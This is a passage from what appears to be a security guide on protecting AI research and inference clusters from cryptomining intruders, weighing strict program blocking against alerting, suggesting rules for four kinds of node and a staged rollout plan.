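The best argument for strict blocking is that in most of the break-ins described earlier, the attackers downloaded a ready-made miner such as XMRig and ran it. An owner who blocked every unapproved program could have stopped many of those miners without knowing their hashes, names or pools. The rule would have worked with nobody watching, and it would work just as well on a miner that no researcher has seen. It may also stop tools that the intruder needs for other purposes, such as scanning for more victims.

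Attackers used ready-made miners because they worked, but strict blocking would give them a reason to write their own. A node set up for AI research already has Python, GPU libraries and often a compiler. An attacker could write a miner as a Python script and use Triton to compile the part that runs on the GPU. Pearl's matrix multiplication is especially close to what Triton's users normally write. None of the attackers described earlier is known to have done this, and it takes more skill than downloading XMRig, so blocking would still stop the least skilled intruders.

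Blocking can also become less effective over time. Each time the policy stops a legitimate job, somebody has to grant an exception, and the quickest ones to grant are broad, such as trusting a whole directory or everything that Python loads. After a year of such exceptions, the policy may still stop some legitimate jobs while letting most miners run. An intruder with root access can also usually switch the policy off, as the attackers behind SANSAR could have done.

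These objections matter most on research machines, which would need the most exceptions. They matter much less on a server that runs one model from a fixed image and does not need to start new programs.

### Different rules for different nodes

A cluster's owner doesn't have to choose one policy for every machine. The table suggests a starting point for four kinds of node.

| Kind of node | Block | Alert only |
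|---|---|---|
| Login nodes, where users connect and submit jobs | Programs in temporary directories, after giving users another place to compile code | New programs in home directories |
| Inference servers | Unsigned images, programs absent from the image, and writing outside a noexec temporary directory | Unusual GPU load |
| Training nodes | Unsigned images, before the job starts | Everything after the first training step, unless somebody confirms an intrusion |
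| Research sandboxes | Connections to unapproved destinations | New programs and packages |

Inference servers can have the strictest rules because their software changes least. A mistake also does the least harm there, since a large service usually runs several copies of the model and can send users' requests to the others while one restarts. The owner has to put compiled code in the image before blocking new code from loading. vLLM, for example, compiles parts of a model and caches them, so the image needs to include that cache.

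Login nodes are a useful place to block an intruder's tools, because people with stolen SSH keys often arrive there first. Blocking a legitimate program there by mistake delays one user and rarely interrupts GPU work. But users compile their own programs on these nodes, so a full allowlist is impractical.

Wrongly blocking a program does the most harm on training nodes, so the checks belong at the start of a job. Research sandboxes exist to run new code, and restricting network connections interferes with that less than restricting programs does. A sandbox can also have few GPUs and no access to valuable weights, which limits the damage from any malicious program that does run.

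Whatever the policy, turning it on everywhere at once is likely to break jobs that nobody remembered. A safer order is:

1. Record what the policy would have refused, without refusing anything. fapolicyd has a permissive mode for this, and interpreters that support Linux's new executability check can make the check and ignore the result.
2. Keep recording long enough to include rare jobs, such as monthly retraining and software updates.
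3. Investigate each would-be refusal before approving the program. A miner that was already running will be among them, and approving the whole list would make it permanent.
4. Move caches, build packages into images and add narrow exceptions for what remains.
5. Start refusing on a few nodes, and let users with urgent jobs avoid them.
6. Extend the policy to the other nodes of the same kind, and keep a quick way to return to recording.

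The number of jobs matters more than the number of weeks. If about 3,000 jobs run without a wrong refusal, the true rate is probably below 0.1%, by the rule of thumb given earlier. An inference service that restarts its containers often may reach that number quickly, while a cluster that runs one large training job at a time could take years. On such a cluster, the owner can test the policy on short copies of the real job, and should change the rules only between runs.
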